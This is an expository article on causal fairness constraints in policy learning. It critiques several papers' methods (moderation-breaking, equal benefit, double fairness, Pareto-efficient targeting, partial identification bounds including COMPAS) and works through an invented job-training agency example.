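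$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid a,s,x]=f(s,x)+g(a,s,x)+h(a,x)$$

The part *f* is beyond the reach of the actions. For the agency, it could be an applicant's chance of a job without training. The part *h* is the effect that an action has on people in every group, and *g* is the interaction, the additional effect that depends on group. The designer looks for the policy with the highest value that satisfies

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[g_\pi(s,X)\mid S=s]-\mathbb{E}[g_\pi(s',X)\mid S=s']\big)^2\le\epsilon\quad\text{for all }s,s'$$

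where *g* with the subscript *π* is the average interaction over the actions the policy takes. The number *ε* is the *slack*. If it is zero, the interaction must add the same amount to the average outcome in every group. The constraint ignores differences in *f*, since no choice of action can change them.

The constraint also ignores differences in *h*, so a policy can satisfy it and still widen the outcome gap. Suppose training raised every applicant's chance of a job by 20 points. The natural split would put all 20 points in *h* and nothing in *g*, and every policy would then satisfy the constraint. The agency could give all 500 places to the better-off group and widen the employment gap from 20 to 40 points. A policy that takes group into account can choose the helpful action more often for one group, so when Gultchin and colleagues describe the common part as unaffected by group, this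 is true only of the effect of each action. A designer who uses this split therefore needs another condition, such as requiring the policy to treat people alike if they differ only in group.

*Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work on capped privilege, describes a similar hypothetical case in which an action helps everyone equally but one group starts with a fixed advantage. No policy changes that advantage, so a cap below it rules out every policy. The moderation-breaking constraint can accept every policy here.

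### Why the data do not fix the split

Under the usual assumptions, the records determine the expected outcome for each kind of person and each action. They don't determine how to divide it into three. A designer can take any quantity *c(a,x)* out of the common part and add it to the interaction without changing the total:

$$f(s,x)+\big[g(a,s,x)+c(a,x)\big]+\big[h(a,x)-c(a,x)\big]$$

In the same way, anything that depends only on *s* and *x* can move between *f* and *g*.

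This freedom can reverse which actions the constraint permits. In one version of the housing example in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, a subsidy adds $100,000 to the ten-year income of someone from the minority and $150,000 to that of someone from the majority. Suppose the designer calls $100,000 the common effect and the other $50,000 an extra gain for the majority. With zero slack, the constraint then permits the subsidy only for the minority member. But the designer could also call $150,000 the common effect and describe the minority as losing $50,000 of it. The constraint then permits the subsidy only for the majority member. Both descriptions predict the same incomes, so no data could be used to choose between them.

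The agency has the same problem. Its most-jobs policy trains all 300 highly qualified better-off applicants, who are 60% of their group, and 200 less qualified worse-off applicants, who are 40% of theirs. If the agency defines the common effect as the plain average of the two groups' effects, the common effect is 20 points for highly qualified applicants and 15 for less qualified ones. The interaction is then 10 points for the better-off trainees and 5 points for the worse-off trainees. The interaction adds 60% × 10 = 6 points to the better-off group's employment rate and 40% × 5 = 2 points to the worse-off group's, a difference of 4 points.

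The difference is 12 points if the agency instead treats the worse-off group's effect as the common one, and 4 points in the worse-off group's favour if it treats the better-off group's effect as common. The table compares four splits for the policies described earlier. Each figure is the better-off group's interaction minus the worse-off group's, in percentage points.

| Policy | Common effect is the average of the groups' effects | Common effect is the worse-off group's | No common effect | Everything in the interaction |
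|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most jobs | 4 | 12 | 10 | 30 |
| Equal training rates | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Equal average benefit | 1 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Smallest gap | 1 | 0 | −16 | 4 |

In the last column, *f* and *h* are both zero, so the interaction includes people's chances without training and the figures are the gaps in employment. Gultchin and colleagues use this extreme split to show that a split into three parts is always possible.

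The policy with the smallest gap meets the constraint perfectly in one column but is the worst of the four when there is no common effect. This happens because the constraint squares the difference in gains, so it penalizes a larger gain for the worse-off group as much as a larger gain for the better-off group. Gultchin and colleagues recommend this constraint when the existing gap is illegitimate, but someone who thinks the gap is unjust will often want the worse-off group to gain more.

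In their experiments, Gultchin and colleagues estimate the split with a neural network that has a separate component for each of the three parts and sums their outputs. The network is trained only to match this total to the recorded outcomes, so the data don't determine how the total is divided among the components. They acknowledge that *g* might absorb the other two parts, report that they did not see this happen, and suggest adding a penalty to prevent it. A penalty would lead the network to one split for computational reasons, not because that split was fairer.

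Gultchin writes in the thesis that the constraint is fully identifiable if there is no unmeasured confounding, because it involves only population averages. This is true of the expected outcomes, but it is true of the interaction only after someone has decided what counts as the common effect.

That decision is made in an appendix to the paper for the simplest case, where all the variables take a limited number of values. The best policy is then the solution to a *linear program*, a standard optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly. If there are only two actions, such as training and no training, the program counts the whole effect of the action as interaction and none of it as common, as in the "no common effect" column of the table. This closes the loophole, because giving every place to one group now creates a difference between the groups.

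If the agency adds its limit of 500 places to this program and sets the slack to zero, the solution is the policy with equal average benefit, which leaves the gap at 20 points. In this form, the moderation-breaking constraint stops a policy from widening the gap but does not narrow it.

The program also differs from the constraint in the main text because it compares groups' total effects instead of their average effects, weighting each kind of person by their share of the whole population. The agency's groups are equally large, so both versions give the same answer when the slack is zero. But if one group made up 7% of the population, its members would have to gain about 13 times as much on average as everyone else for the totals to match. A designer who uses the program should first divide each group's total effect by the group's size. For three or more actions, the printed formula is unclear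 about which part counts as common.

### The equal benefit constraint

The equal benefit constraint compares each person's outcome under the new policy with the same person's outcome under the baseline policy. It requires these gains to have the same distribution in every group:

$$P(Y_\pi-Y_\varnothing\le z\mid S=s)=P(Y_\pi-Y_\varnothing\le z\mid S=s')\quad\text{for every }z$$

Here *Y* with subscript *π* is the outcome under the new policy, and *Y* with subscript ∅ is the outcome under the baseline policy. The constraint is stronger than requiring equal average gains. If everyone in one group gained $1,000, while half of another group gained $5,000 and the other half lost $3,000, the average gains would be equal but the constraint would fail.

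The records don't identify the distribution of gains, because nobody experiences both policies. Suppose the agency's baseline is to train nobody, and it adopts the policy with equal average benefit, which raises employment by 60 jobs in each group. Among the 200 better-off applicants it trains, training might help 60 people and harm nobody, or help 80 and harm 20. Among the 300 worse-off applicants, it might help 60 and harm nobody, or help 120 and harm 60. The gains could therefore have the same distribution in both groups, or training could leave three times as many worse-off applicants as better-off applicants without a job they would otherwise have had.

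Gultchin and colleagues narrow the possibilities with an assumption about the shape of the distributions. Their method is for continuous actions, such as a level of funding, and both policies must choose the action with the same amount of normally distributed random variation. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, they also assume that outcomes under the two policies follow a joint normal distribution, with the same variance *V* under each policy and for every kind of person. The only remaining unknown is the correlation *ρ* between a person's two outcomes. If *μ* is the average gain for people of some kind, the share of them who gain *z* or less is

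$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{2V(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

where *Φ* is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

If *ρ* is 1, unrecorded factors affect a person's outcome equally under both policies, and everyone of that kind gains exactly *μ*. If *ρ* is −1, the people who would do unusually well under one policy would do unusually badly under the other, and gains vary as much as possible. These two extremes give the smallest and largest possible share at each value of *z*. Suppose a new policy raises some people's earnings by $2,000 on average, and their earnings have a standard deviation of $5,000. The share who lose money could be from 0% to 42%.

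The method averages the smallest possible shares over everyone in a group to get a lower bound, and the largest to get an upper bound. It then looks for a policy under which the groups have nearly the same lower bounds and nearly the same upper bounds at a range of values of *z*. Gultchin and colleagues reason that the designer would then have no evidence that the gains are distributed differently. The distributions could still differ even if the bounds were identical. For example, if *ρ* were 1 in one group and −1 in the other, nobody in the first group would lose money, but 42% of the second would.

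Assuming equal variance gives any two people with the same expected gain the same bounds, whatever their group. The groups' bounds therefore match whenever their expected gains have the same distribution, and a designer could check this without considering the correlation. If outcomes are less predictable in one group than in the other, the method will miss a difference in how many people the policy might harm.

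Gultchin and colleagues defend the assumption of a normal distribution by arguing that whatever the recorded characteristics leave unexplained is probably the sum of many small factors, and such sums tend to be approximately normal. They also prove that the error in the estimated share is no larger than a standard measure of the distance between the true joint distribution and the assumed one. This bound is hard to use in practice because the distance depends on the true joint distribution, which nobody can observe.

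*Fréchet bounds* avoid the assumption by using only the distribution of outcomes under each policy separately. If an event has probability *u* under one policy and *v* under the other, the probability *C* that it would happen to the same person under both satisfies

$$\max\{u+v-1,\,0\}\le C\le\min\{u,v\}$$

For the agency, these bounds give the same ranges as before for the number of people training might harm. Gultchin and colleagues note that the bounds take more computation because the designer has to estimate whole distributions, not only averages. The bounds can also be very wide when the probabilities are near 50%.

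Matching such bounds can lead to a strange policy. The agency's policy with equal average benefit fails the test because training might harm up to 20 people in the better-off group and up to 60 in the worse-off group. The policy that produces the most jobs while passing the test trains about 143 highly qualified and 95 less qualified better-off applicants, and 262 less qualified worse-off ones. Each group gets about 52 extra jobs, and training might harm up to 52 people in each. Total extra jobs fall from 120 under equal average benefit to 105. The possible harm falls slightly in the worse-off group but more than doubles in the better-off group, where the agency has moved places to people whom training helps less and might harm more.

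### The school and infant-health experiments

Gultchin and colleagues tested both constraints on the New York schools data that Kusner and colleagues had compiled. The sensitive attribute was whether most of a school's students were white. The other characteristics were the school's counsellors and whether it offered calculus and other advanced courses. The data contained no suitable action, so the researchers invented a funding level for each school from a formula based on these characteristics. They then combined the real share of students who took college entrance exams with invented effects of funding to create a new outcome. The experiment can therefore show whether the method finds policies that satisfy the constraints, but not whether funding would help these schools.

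For the moderation-breaking constraint, the researchers also used data from the Infant Health and Development Program, which gave premature babies with low birth weight intensive child care and home visits. The action was the number of days a child took part, the outcome was a cognitive test score at age three, and the sensitive attribute was whether the mother was white. Families had decided how often to attend, but the researchers imagined someone else assigning the days and generated 20,000 cases from models fitted to the data. If families who attended more often also differed in unrecorded ways that affected test scores, the estimated effect of an extra day would be wrong.

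A policy that maximises an estimated outcome may recommend actions far outside those in the historical data. Gultchin and colleagues limited this with *action clipping*. For each kind of school or child, they found the lowest and highest past actions and let the policy go beyond either by at most the difference between them. For example, if schools of some kind had received funding levels between 0.4 and 0.6, the policy could choose any level from 0.2 to 0.8. Clipping prevents the most extreme recommendations, but two thirds of the allowed range is still outside the range of the data, where the estimates depend on the neural network's extrapolation.

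In both datasets, the policies with the moderation-breaking constraint had a higher expected outcome than the baseline policy. Allowing more slack raised the average outcome further, and most of the increase went to majority-white schools and the children of white mothers. With little slack, the policy gave many of these schools lower levels of funding and many of these children fewer days, and gave the other groups as many high levels as clipping allowed. It therefore reduced the difference in the interaction partly by giving the advantaged groups less of something that would have helped them. Without the constraint, leaving the sensitive attribute out of the policy changed neither the average outcome nor the value of the constraint.

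The researchers tested the equal benefit constraint only on the schools, because the infant data did not fit its assumptions about distributions. They generated the schools' outcomes themselves, which let them calculate what each school would really have gained. They made the random variation in those outcomes normally distributed, as the constraint assumes, so this was a favourable test. Tightening the constraint hardly changed the average outcome in either group, and the constrained policy still had a higher expected outcome than the baseline. Leaving out the sensitive attribute made the policy slightly worse on both fairness and average outcome.

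The baseline policy necessarily scored best on fairness. Keeping the old policy gives everyone a gain of zero, so the distribution of gains is the same in every group. A designer therefore has to consider how much people gain as well as whether a policy meets the equal benefit constraint.

The evidence that neither group loses is weak for the majority-white schools. There were only about 24 of them among the 345 schools (7%), and the estimate of their outcomes was unusually high. The researchers estimated the value of each policy by *inverse probability weighting*, which gives more weight to past cases whose action was likely under the new policy and unlikely under the old one. With so few schools, a handful of cases with large weights can determine the result. The method also favours policies that resemble past decisions, which Gultchin and colleagues say partly explains why the constrained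 and unconstrained policies recommended similar funding.

### Injustices beyond the reach of the actions

Gultchin and colleagues note that their methods assume no unmeasured confounding and a single decision for each person, and that their experiments include only two groups. They also note that the methods assume a stationary world and so don't account for how today's decisions change who applies next year and in what circumstances.

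The most important caveat concerns what the available actions cannot change. If the data reflect biased processes outside the organisation's control, those processes will continue, and the estimates of what is possible will take them as given. For example, when the agency trains nobody, employers hire a smaller share of worse-off applicants than of better-off applicants with the same qualification. The equal benefit constraint treats this prejudice as part of the baseline, while under the moderation-breaking constraint it can fall within the part of the outcome that actions do not affect, which the constraint ignores. In either case, the agency could truthfully report that its policy satisfies a fairness constraint while worse-off applicants remained as far behind as before.

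Gultchin and colleagues call the action space a property of the real world, but organisations can often influence it. The agency might be able to pay for work placements or offer employers a wage subsidy, and either could change how employers treat worse-off applicants. If it considers only training places, the effects of employers' prejudice will look like something it cannot change. Kusner and colleagues similarly argue in *Causal Interventions for Fairness* that no algorithm can narrow a gap using actions that help everyone equally, so the organisation needs to design better actions.

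## Finding out whether any available policy can meet the constraint

A designer can easily write a fairness constraint that no available policy satisfies. Suppose the agency requires both groups to have the same employment rate. Even if it trains the whole worse-off group and nobody else, 48% of that group will have jobs, compared with 52% of the better-off group, and no other allocation leaves a smaller gap. An optimisation program given this constraint would find no solution. If the agency replaced the constraint with a penalty for unequal rates, the program would return a policy, but the agency might not realise that equality was impossible.

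*Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations* (Zhu, Wu and Zheng, 2026) describes a method for finding the policy with the best average outcome among those that give every subpopulation at least a minimum outcome. One possible answer is that no policy qualifies, which would be correct if the agency wanted at least half of each group to have a job.

A designer can rule out some candidates without checking whether they meet the minimum. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, treatment A has an average outcome of 1 in each of two equally large subpopulations. Treatment B has an average of 1 in the first and slightly below 0 in the second. If the minimum is 0, establishing that B fails could take a huge number of observations. But B's overall average is only about half of A's, so A is the better choice whether or not B meets the minimum. Their method also involves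 choosing which observations to collect next, which an agency with only past records can't do.

### Equal outcomes for equally qualified people

Bian and colleagues work out when a policy can give people with the same recorded characteristics the same expected outcome, whatever their group. The agency can train any share of each kind of applicant, so it can bring their employment rate to any level between the rates without and with training. A policy that equalises outcomes exists if the two groups' ranges overlap at every level of qualification.

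| Qualification | Better-off group's range | Worse-off group's range | Rate both can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60–90% | 50–60% | 60% |
| Low | 40–50% | 20–40% | 40% |

The ranges meet at a single point in each row. The only policy that equalises outcomes in this sense is to train everyone in the worse-off group and no one in the better-off group, which takes exactly 500 places.

Bian and colleagues state the condition in two cases. Write *mₐ(s,x)* for the expected outcome of people in group *s* with characteristics *x* under action *a*. If the same action is better for both groups, call it *a\** and the other action *a′*. The condition is then

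$$\min_s m_{a^*}(s,x)\ \ge\ \max_s m_{a'}(s,x)$$

For highly qualified applicants, the lowest rate with training (in the worse-off group) and the highest rate without training (in the better-off group) are both 60%, so training just offsets the effect of group. In the second case, the action helps one group and harms the other, and an equalising policy exists if neither group does better than the other under both actions.

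The agency's figures pass this test by the narrowest possible margin. If training brought highly qualified worse-off applicants to 59% instead of 60%, no policy would equalise outcomes, and an agency that has to estimate these rates could not tell 59% from 60%. Exact equality also becomes less likely as the agency records more characteristics, because the ranges must overlap for every combination of them.

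Even when the policy exists, it leaves the 4-point gap between the groups' overall rates. Equally qualified people have equal chances, but a larger share of the better-off group is highly qualified. "Equal outcomes" can therefore mean equal outcomes for similar people or equal averages for whole groups, and neither guarantees the other. Suppose training brought the worse-off group to 55% at high qualification and 60% at low. The agency could then equalise the groups' overall rates, but under every policy, highly qualified applicants from the worse-off group would still have a lower rate than those from the better-off group.

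Bian and colleagues extend the condition to counterfactual fairness, which compares each person's expected outcome with the one they would have had in the other group. If the groups' qualifications differ only because of group membership, at least 100 of the less qualified applicants in the worse-off group would have been highly qualified in the better-off group. These applicants have at most a 40% chance of a job but would have had at least a 60% chance in the better-off group, so none of the agency's available policies is counterfactually fair.

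### Equal actions as well

A stricter aim is to give equally qualified people the same chance of training and the same chance of a job. If the agency trains a share *p* of both groups at some level of qualification, the gap in outcomes is a weighted average of the gap without training and the gap with training. Equality requires

$$(1-p)\,[m_0(s,x)-m_0(s',x)]+p\,[m_1(s,x)-m_1(s',x)]=0$$

Bian and colleagues prove that such a policy exists only if, at every level of qualification, the two gaps have opposite signs or one of them is zero. This means the group that is behind without the action must catch up or move ahead with it. Suppose that, among highly qualified applicants, training raised the rate from 60% to 70% for the better-off group and from 50% to 80% for the worse-off group. Training half of each group would give both a rate of 65%.

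In the agency's actual figures, the better-off group leads among highly qualified applicants by 10 points without training and 30 points with it. Among less qualified applicants, it leads by 20 points without training and 10 points with it. No policy equalises both actions and outcomes. With equal actions, the agency gets closest by training all the less qualified applicants and nobody else, which leaves a 10-point gap at each level.

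### Limited places and preferential treatment

A shortage of places can rule out further policies. He, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments*, set a limit on the number of people treated, on the difference in treatment rates between similar people from different groups, and on the gap between the groups' average outcomes. Since all of these are linear in the treatment rates, a linear program can find the best policy or establish that none exists. The same program could minimise the gap first, so that the designer knows how small a limit is possible. For the agency, the smallest gaps are as follows:

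| Places | Same training rate for equally qualified people | Different rates allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.4 points | 16 points |
| 250 | 16 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 12 points | 4 points |

With 500 places, the agency cannot keep the gap within 10 points if it insists on selecting equally qualified people at the same rate, but it can if it is allowed to prefer worse-off applicants.

Preferential treatment can also increase the total benefit for a given gap. With a 12-point limit on the gap and equal rates for both groups, the agency has to train all the less qualified applicants, which creates 80 extra jobs. If the rates can differ, it could train all 300 less qualified worse-off applicants and 100 highly qualified applicants from each group, which would create 100 extra jobs instead of 80 with the same 12-point gap.

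He, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in test score data from about 2,000 US counties. They compared counties with an above-median and a below-median share of Black households, and treated above-median school funding as the action. Some limits on the score gap were impossible to meet, and more were impossible when fewer counties could receive the higher funding. Allowing different funding rates made some of these limits feasible and raised the highest achievable average score. It also made the higher funding more likely for counties in Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and the Carolinas.

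These results depend on the estimated effects of funding. Counties with more money may differ in ways that the 19 recorded features don't capture, and splitting funding at the median doesn't show how much extra money each county would need. The study is therefore better evidence about how the constraints interact than about where to send school funds.

### Choosing among imperfect policies

When no policy makes both actions and outcomes fair, Bian and colleagues give each policy two scores:

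$$\Delta_1=\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi(s,X)-\pi(s',X))^2\big],\qquad \Delta_2=\mathbb{E}\big[(m_\pi(s,X)-m_\pi(s',X))^2\big]$$

*π(s,X)* is the probability of the action, and *m_π* is the expected outcome under the policy. Both scores compare people with the same characteristics, and zero means perfect fairness. The method, *double fairness learning*, looks for policies on which neither score can fall without the other rising. These policies form a *fairness frontier*, and the method picks the one with the highest value.

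The agency's frontier runs between two policies. The first trains all the less qualified applicants, and its actions are perfectly fair. The second trains the whole worse-off group, and its outcomes are perfectly fair for equally qualified people. Moving from the first policy to the second, the agency gradually shifts places from less qualified better-off applicants to highly qualified worse-off ones. Both groups gain 10 points from training, so every policy on the frontier creates 80 extra jobs, and the agency cannot use value to choose between them. The method cannot select the best unconstrained policy, which creates 130 extra jobs, because it considers value only after fairness.

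One way to find the frontier is to minimise a weighted sum, *α*Δ₁ + (1 − *α*)Δ₂, for many values of *α* between 0 and 1, but this can miss some policies on it. Suppose an organisation has only three possible rules, with (Δ₁, Δ₂) scores of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). All three are on the frontier, but the weighted sum never selects the middle one. Its sum is always 6, while the first rule's is lower whenever *α* is above 0.4 and the third rule's is lower whenever *α* is below 0.6. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, shows the same problem in a drawing. When a frontier bulges towards higher scores, weighted sums find only its two ends.

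The *Tchebycheff method* minimises the larger of the two weighted scores:

$$M_\alpha(\pi)=\max\{\alpha\Delta_1(\pi),\,(1-\alpha)\Delta_2(\pi)\}$$

With equal weights, this is 3 for the middle rule and 5 for the others. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that suitable weights exist for every policy on the frontier, whatever the frontier's shape. The method can also select a policy that is slightly too unfair. A rule with scores of 6 and 6 would tie with one with 6 and 4, because only the larger score counts. Bian and colleagues break such ties by choosing the policy with the lower total.

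Weighted sums work well if the organisation can randomise freely between rules. Tossing a coin between the first and third rules would give scores no higher than 5 and 5, so the rule with 6 and 6 would no longer be on the frontier. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for sequences of decisions, weighted sums can likewise find every efficient policy when all randomised policies are allowed, but can miss some when each decision has to be deterministic. The Tchebycheff method is therefore most useful to an organisation that wants a simple rule, such as a cut-off on a score.

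### Results for insurance and entrepreneurship training

Bian and colleagues tested double fairness learning on records of 18,276 Belgian motor-insurance customers and 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme for students in North America, with gender as the sensitive attribute in both datasets. Value was the insurer's revenue in the first dataset and the share of applicants who go on to work in a start-up in the second. Without a limit on places, the best admissions policy would have admitted everyone to the programme, so they capped admissions at 179, the number the programme had actually admitted.

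| Method | Insurance: value | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness | Training: value | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Double fairness | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Action fairness only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Outcome fairness only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
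| Both, by weighted sums | −10.17 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

In the insurance data, double fairness learning removed most of both kinds of unfairness. Its revenue was about 8% lower than that of the best unconstrained policy, and much closer to that of the other fairness methods. Bian and colleagues describe its value as similar to the unconstrained policy's, which is generous.

The method kept nearly all of the value in the training data. However, if the estimates are right, its policy cannot be on the true fairness frontier, because the policy that targeted only action fairness has lower scores for both kinds of unfairness. This is probably because the method allows some *slack* for estimation error, so it can choose a policy that is near the frontier but not on it. With 335 people, the formula that Bian and colleagues give for the insurance data would produce a slack of about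 0.26. That is larger than either of the chosen policy's unfairness scores, so the method has room to trade fairness for value.

The scores are averages of squared differences, so the remaining unfairness is also larger than it looks. An outcome score of 0.06 corresponds to a typical difference of about 24 percentage points between men and women with the same characteristics. The advantage over weighted sums also depends on the definition of fairness. When the researchers used counterfactual fairness in the training data, the two methods had the same value and outcome unfairness, and nearly the same action unfairness (0.09 and 0.10).

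### Starting with the efficient policies

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, put welfare before fairness. They first keep only the policies that are not *Pareto dominated*, meaning that no feasible alternative would make one group better off without making the other worse off. They then choose the fairest of these by the policymaker's preferred measure. Their motivation is the medical principle "first do no harm", under which a health agency should not make everyone less healthy to make them more equal.

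This procedure always has a solution, because some efficient policy always exists. It also rules out equalising the groups' gains by training nobody, because the unused places could help someone. If unfairness is the difference between the groups' average gains, the procedure selects the invented agency's policy with equal average benefit, which gives each group 60 extra jobs. The policy at the action-fair end of the double fairness frontier also gives the worse-off group 60, but gives the better-off group only 20.

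The result still depends mostly on how unfairness is measured. The same procedure would divide the training places equally if unfairness meant unequal training rates, but would give every place to the worse-off group if it meant the final gap in employment.

Viviano and Bradic applied their method to the same entrepreneurship data, with at most 150 places. In one version, the policy with the highest average outcome led to start-up work for an estimated 37.6% of women and 27.2% of men. The efficient policy with the smallest difference in admission rates raised the figure for women to 43.3% and lowered it for men to 20.8%. Because only about a quarter of applicants were women, the share of all applicants in start-up work fell from about 30% to 27%. An efficient policy can therefore still leave one group much worse off than another policy would. The estimates are rough because the data include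 only about 89 women.

They also used weighted sums to find the efficient policies. Because their main rules were deterministic, this method may have missed some of those policies. They report that allowing randomised rules enlarged the efficient set.

Bearth and colleagues prefer to maximise value under a fairness constraint, because a policymaker may accept a loss in one group for the sake of fairness even when the other group gains nothing. Such a loss is easier to defend for jobs or income than for medical treatment. Viviano and Bradic's method can accommodate a legally required fairness rule by removing every policy that breaks it before looking for efficient ones. The designer then has to check again that at least one policy remains.

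## Bounding the unfairness when the data leave it open

A policy that meets a fairness constraint according to the estimated effects can violate it if those estimates are wrong. The agency's policy with equal average benefit trains 200 of the highly qualified better-off applicants and all 300 of the less qualified worse-off ones. It leaves the employment gap at 20 points only if training adds 20 points to those 300 people's chance of a job. The agency can't confirm that figure from its records, because caseworkers may have had unrecorded reasons for choosing whom to train.

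*Partial identification* means finding every value a quantity could take given the data and the assumptions the designer accepts. Suppose the agency is confident that 20% of these applicants would find work without training, but knows only that training raises that rate by 10 to 30 percentage points. Training all 300 then creates 30 to 90 extra jobs. The worse-off group's employment rate would be between 38% and 50%, compared with 64% in the better-off group. The gap, originally 20 points, would be between 14 and 26 points, so the policy could narrow it or widen it.

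*Sensitivity analysis* measures how badly an assumption would have to fail to overturn a conclusion. If training adds *e* points for these applicants, the gap is 32 − 0.6*e*. Suppose the agency has promised to keep the gap below 25 points. It will break the promise if the effect is below about 11.7 points, so its estimate of 20 would have to be more than 8 points too high. In the earlier example, caseworkers' unrecorded impressions of motivation inflated an estimate by 12 points, so a hidden factor of that strength would be enough to break the promise. The agency would break a promise not to widen the gap at all if the estimate were even slightly too high.

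*Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) sorts the existing methods in a similar way. Some calculate bounds on an effect for an assumed strength of confounding, and others calculate how strong confounding must be to explain the effect away. An analyst can often do both by repeating the first calculation with stronger and stronger confounding.

### Early work on counterfactual fairness

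Counterfactual fairness depends on what each person would have been like in another group, which the records don't show. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, proposed bounding the unknown quantity. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (2021) gives a formula for a bound of this kind. In a simplified form, it is

$$\min_b \pi(s',b)\ \le\ P(A_{s'}=1\mid s,x)\ \le\ \max_b \pi(s',b)$$

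where *b* stands for the characteristics that the sensitive attribute may affect. The designer changes the person's group, tries every possible value of those characteristics, and notes the lowest and highest chance of receiving the action.

Under the policy with equal average benefit, every less qualified worse-off applicant gets a place. If she had been in the better-off group, she would have had a 67% chance of a place if highly qualified and no chance otherwise. Both chances are below 100%, so the policy is counterfactually unfair in her favour, whatever her qualification would have been. A highly qualified worse-off applicant gets no place. In the better-off group, her chance would have been between 0% and 67%, so we can't tell from the bound whether the policy is unfair to her.

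*PC-Fairness* (2019) gives a more general method that also uses information about how common each possibility is. It lists all the ways a variable could respond to its causes. For qualification, there are four types of people: those who would be highly qualified in either group, in neither group, only in the better-off group, or only in the worse-off group. The share of each type is unknown, so the method searches for the shares that fit the data and give the lowest and highest unfairness. If the data determine the unfairness exactly, the two results are equal.

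By the earlier calculation, between 100 and all 300 of the less qualified worse-off applicants would have been highly qualified had they been in the better-off group. Their average chance of a place there would have been between 22% and 67%. The simpler bound allowed anything from 0% to 67%.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) starts from a causal model without hidden confounding and calculates the most that a given amount of confounding could reduce counterfactual fairness. It provides a fast procedure for confounding between two variables and a numerical search for more than two. In the cases tested, even with strong confounding, predictors designed to be counterfactually fair lost less fairness than ordinary ones, including those that merely left out the sensitive attribute.

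### Bounds for the COMPAS scores

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) develops a method that can bound any counterfactual fairness measure if the recorded variables take a limited number of values. It focuses on three effects: the direct effect of race on a risk score, the indirect effect through mediators such as prior convictions, and the *spurious effect*, which comes from common causes, such as a birthplace related to both race and the score. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives bounds on the same three effects from the most extreme outcomes and mediators that hidden factors allow.

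Rho and colleagues first run a causal discovery algorithm, which uses patterns of dependence in the records to list the causal graphs that could have produced them. They then remove any graph that contradicts what they know, such as one in which a criminal record affects a person's age. For each remaining graph, they represent the hidden factors by variables with a limited number of states, and prove how many states are enough. With four yes-or-no variables, 17 states are enough.

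A computer then assigns a hidden state to every record, chooses functions that turn these states into the recorded values, redraws the frequencies of the states, and calculates the fairness measure in the resulting model. It repeats this thousands of times. For the COMPAS reoffending scores, the researchers discarded the first 2,000 rounds, kept the next 4,000, and reported the range containing the middle 95% of results. They counted scores above 5 out of 10 as high.

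| Change | Effect on the chance of a high score | 95% interval (points) | Excludes zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, from other to Black | Spurious | 23.5 to 27.7 | Yes |
| Age, from under 30 to over 30 | Direct | −23.5 to 0.1 | No, narrowly |
| Age, from over 30 to under 30, among people over 30 | Direct | 3.3 to 45.1 | Yes |
| Sex, from female to male | Indirect | −5.8 to 17.4 | No |
| Sex, from female to male | Spurious | −12.8 to 15.2 | No |

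The interval for race is less informative than it looks. The graph has no path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption. The spurious effect must then equal the plain difference between Black and other defendants, which is 25.4 points. Calculating this difference doesn't require bounds, and attributing all of it to common causes relies on the graph. Nabi and colleagues, who also studied COMPAS, assumed instead that race can affect prior convictions.

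With this graph, the scores are counterfactually fair with respect to race. Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious effect is still unfair, because an algorithm can use a variable such as a postcode as a stand-in for race. The scores therefore meet one causal criterion but differ by 25 points on another.

The evidence about age is also mixed. Both direct effects in the table suggest that being older lowers the score. But the interval for the direct effect of being over 30, averaged over all defendants, runs from −0.4 to 9.8 points, and most of that range would mean a higher score.

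In a simulation with 50,000 records, the method's intervals contained the true values of all three effects. These intervals cover the middle 95% of results, but they are not guaranteed bounds. When several models are consistent with the data, the intervals depend partly on how often the sampling procedure draws each one, and more records would not remove this dependence. An auditor who wants the worst case can use the lowest and highest results instead.

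### Auditing decisions with unrecorded reasons

An auditor may want to know whether patients who would die without a drug are equally likely to receive it in every group, but doctors often see signs of risk that the records omit. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) uses data from before the drug was available to estimate how many patients would die without it. This estimate assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics faced the same risk before and after the drug became available.

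Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of the treated patients would have survived anyway, so doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90, or between 44% and 56%. In general, if doctors treat a share *t* of patients and a share *r* would die untreated, the treatment rate among those who would die satisfies

$$\frac{\max\{0,\,t+r-1\}}{r}\ \le\ P(A=1\mid \text{would die untreated})\ \le\ \min\left\{1,\frac{t}{r}\right\}$$

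The auditor calculates these bounds for each kind of patient and then averages them. Yan and colleagues studied the related problem of bounding how many people a treatment harms, and showed that averaging the bounds for each group never gives a wider range than bounding the whole population at once.

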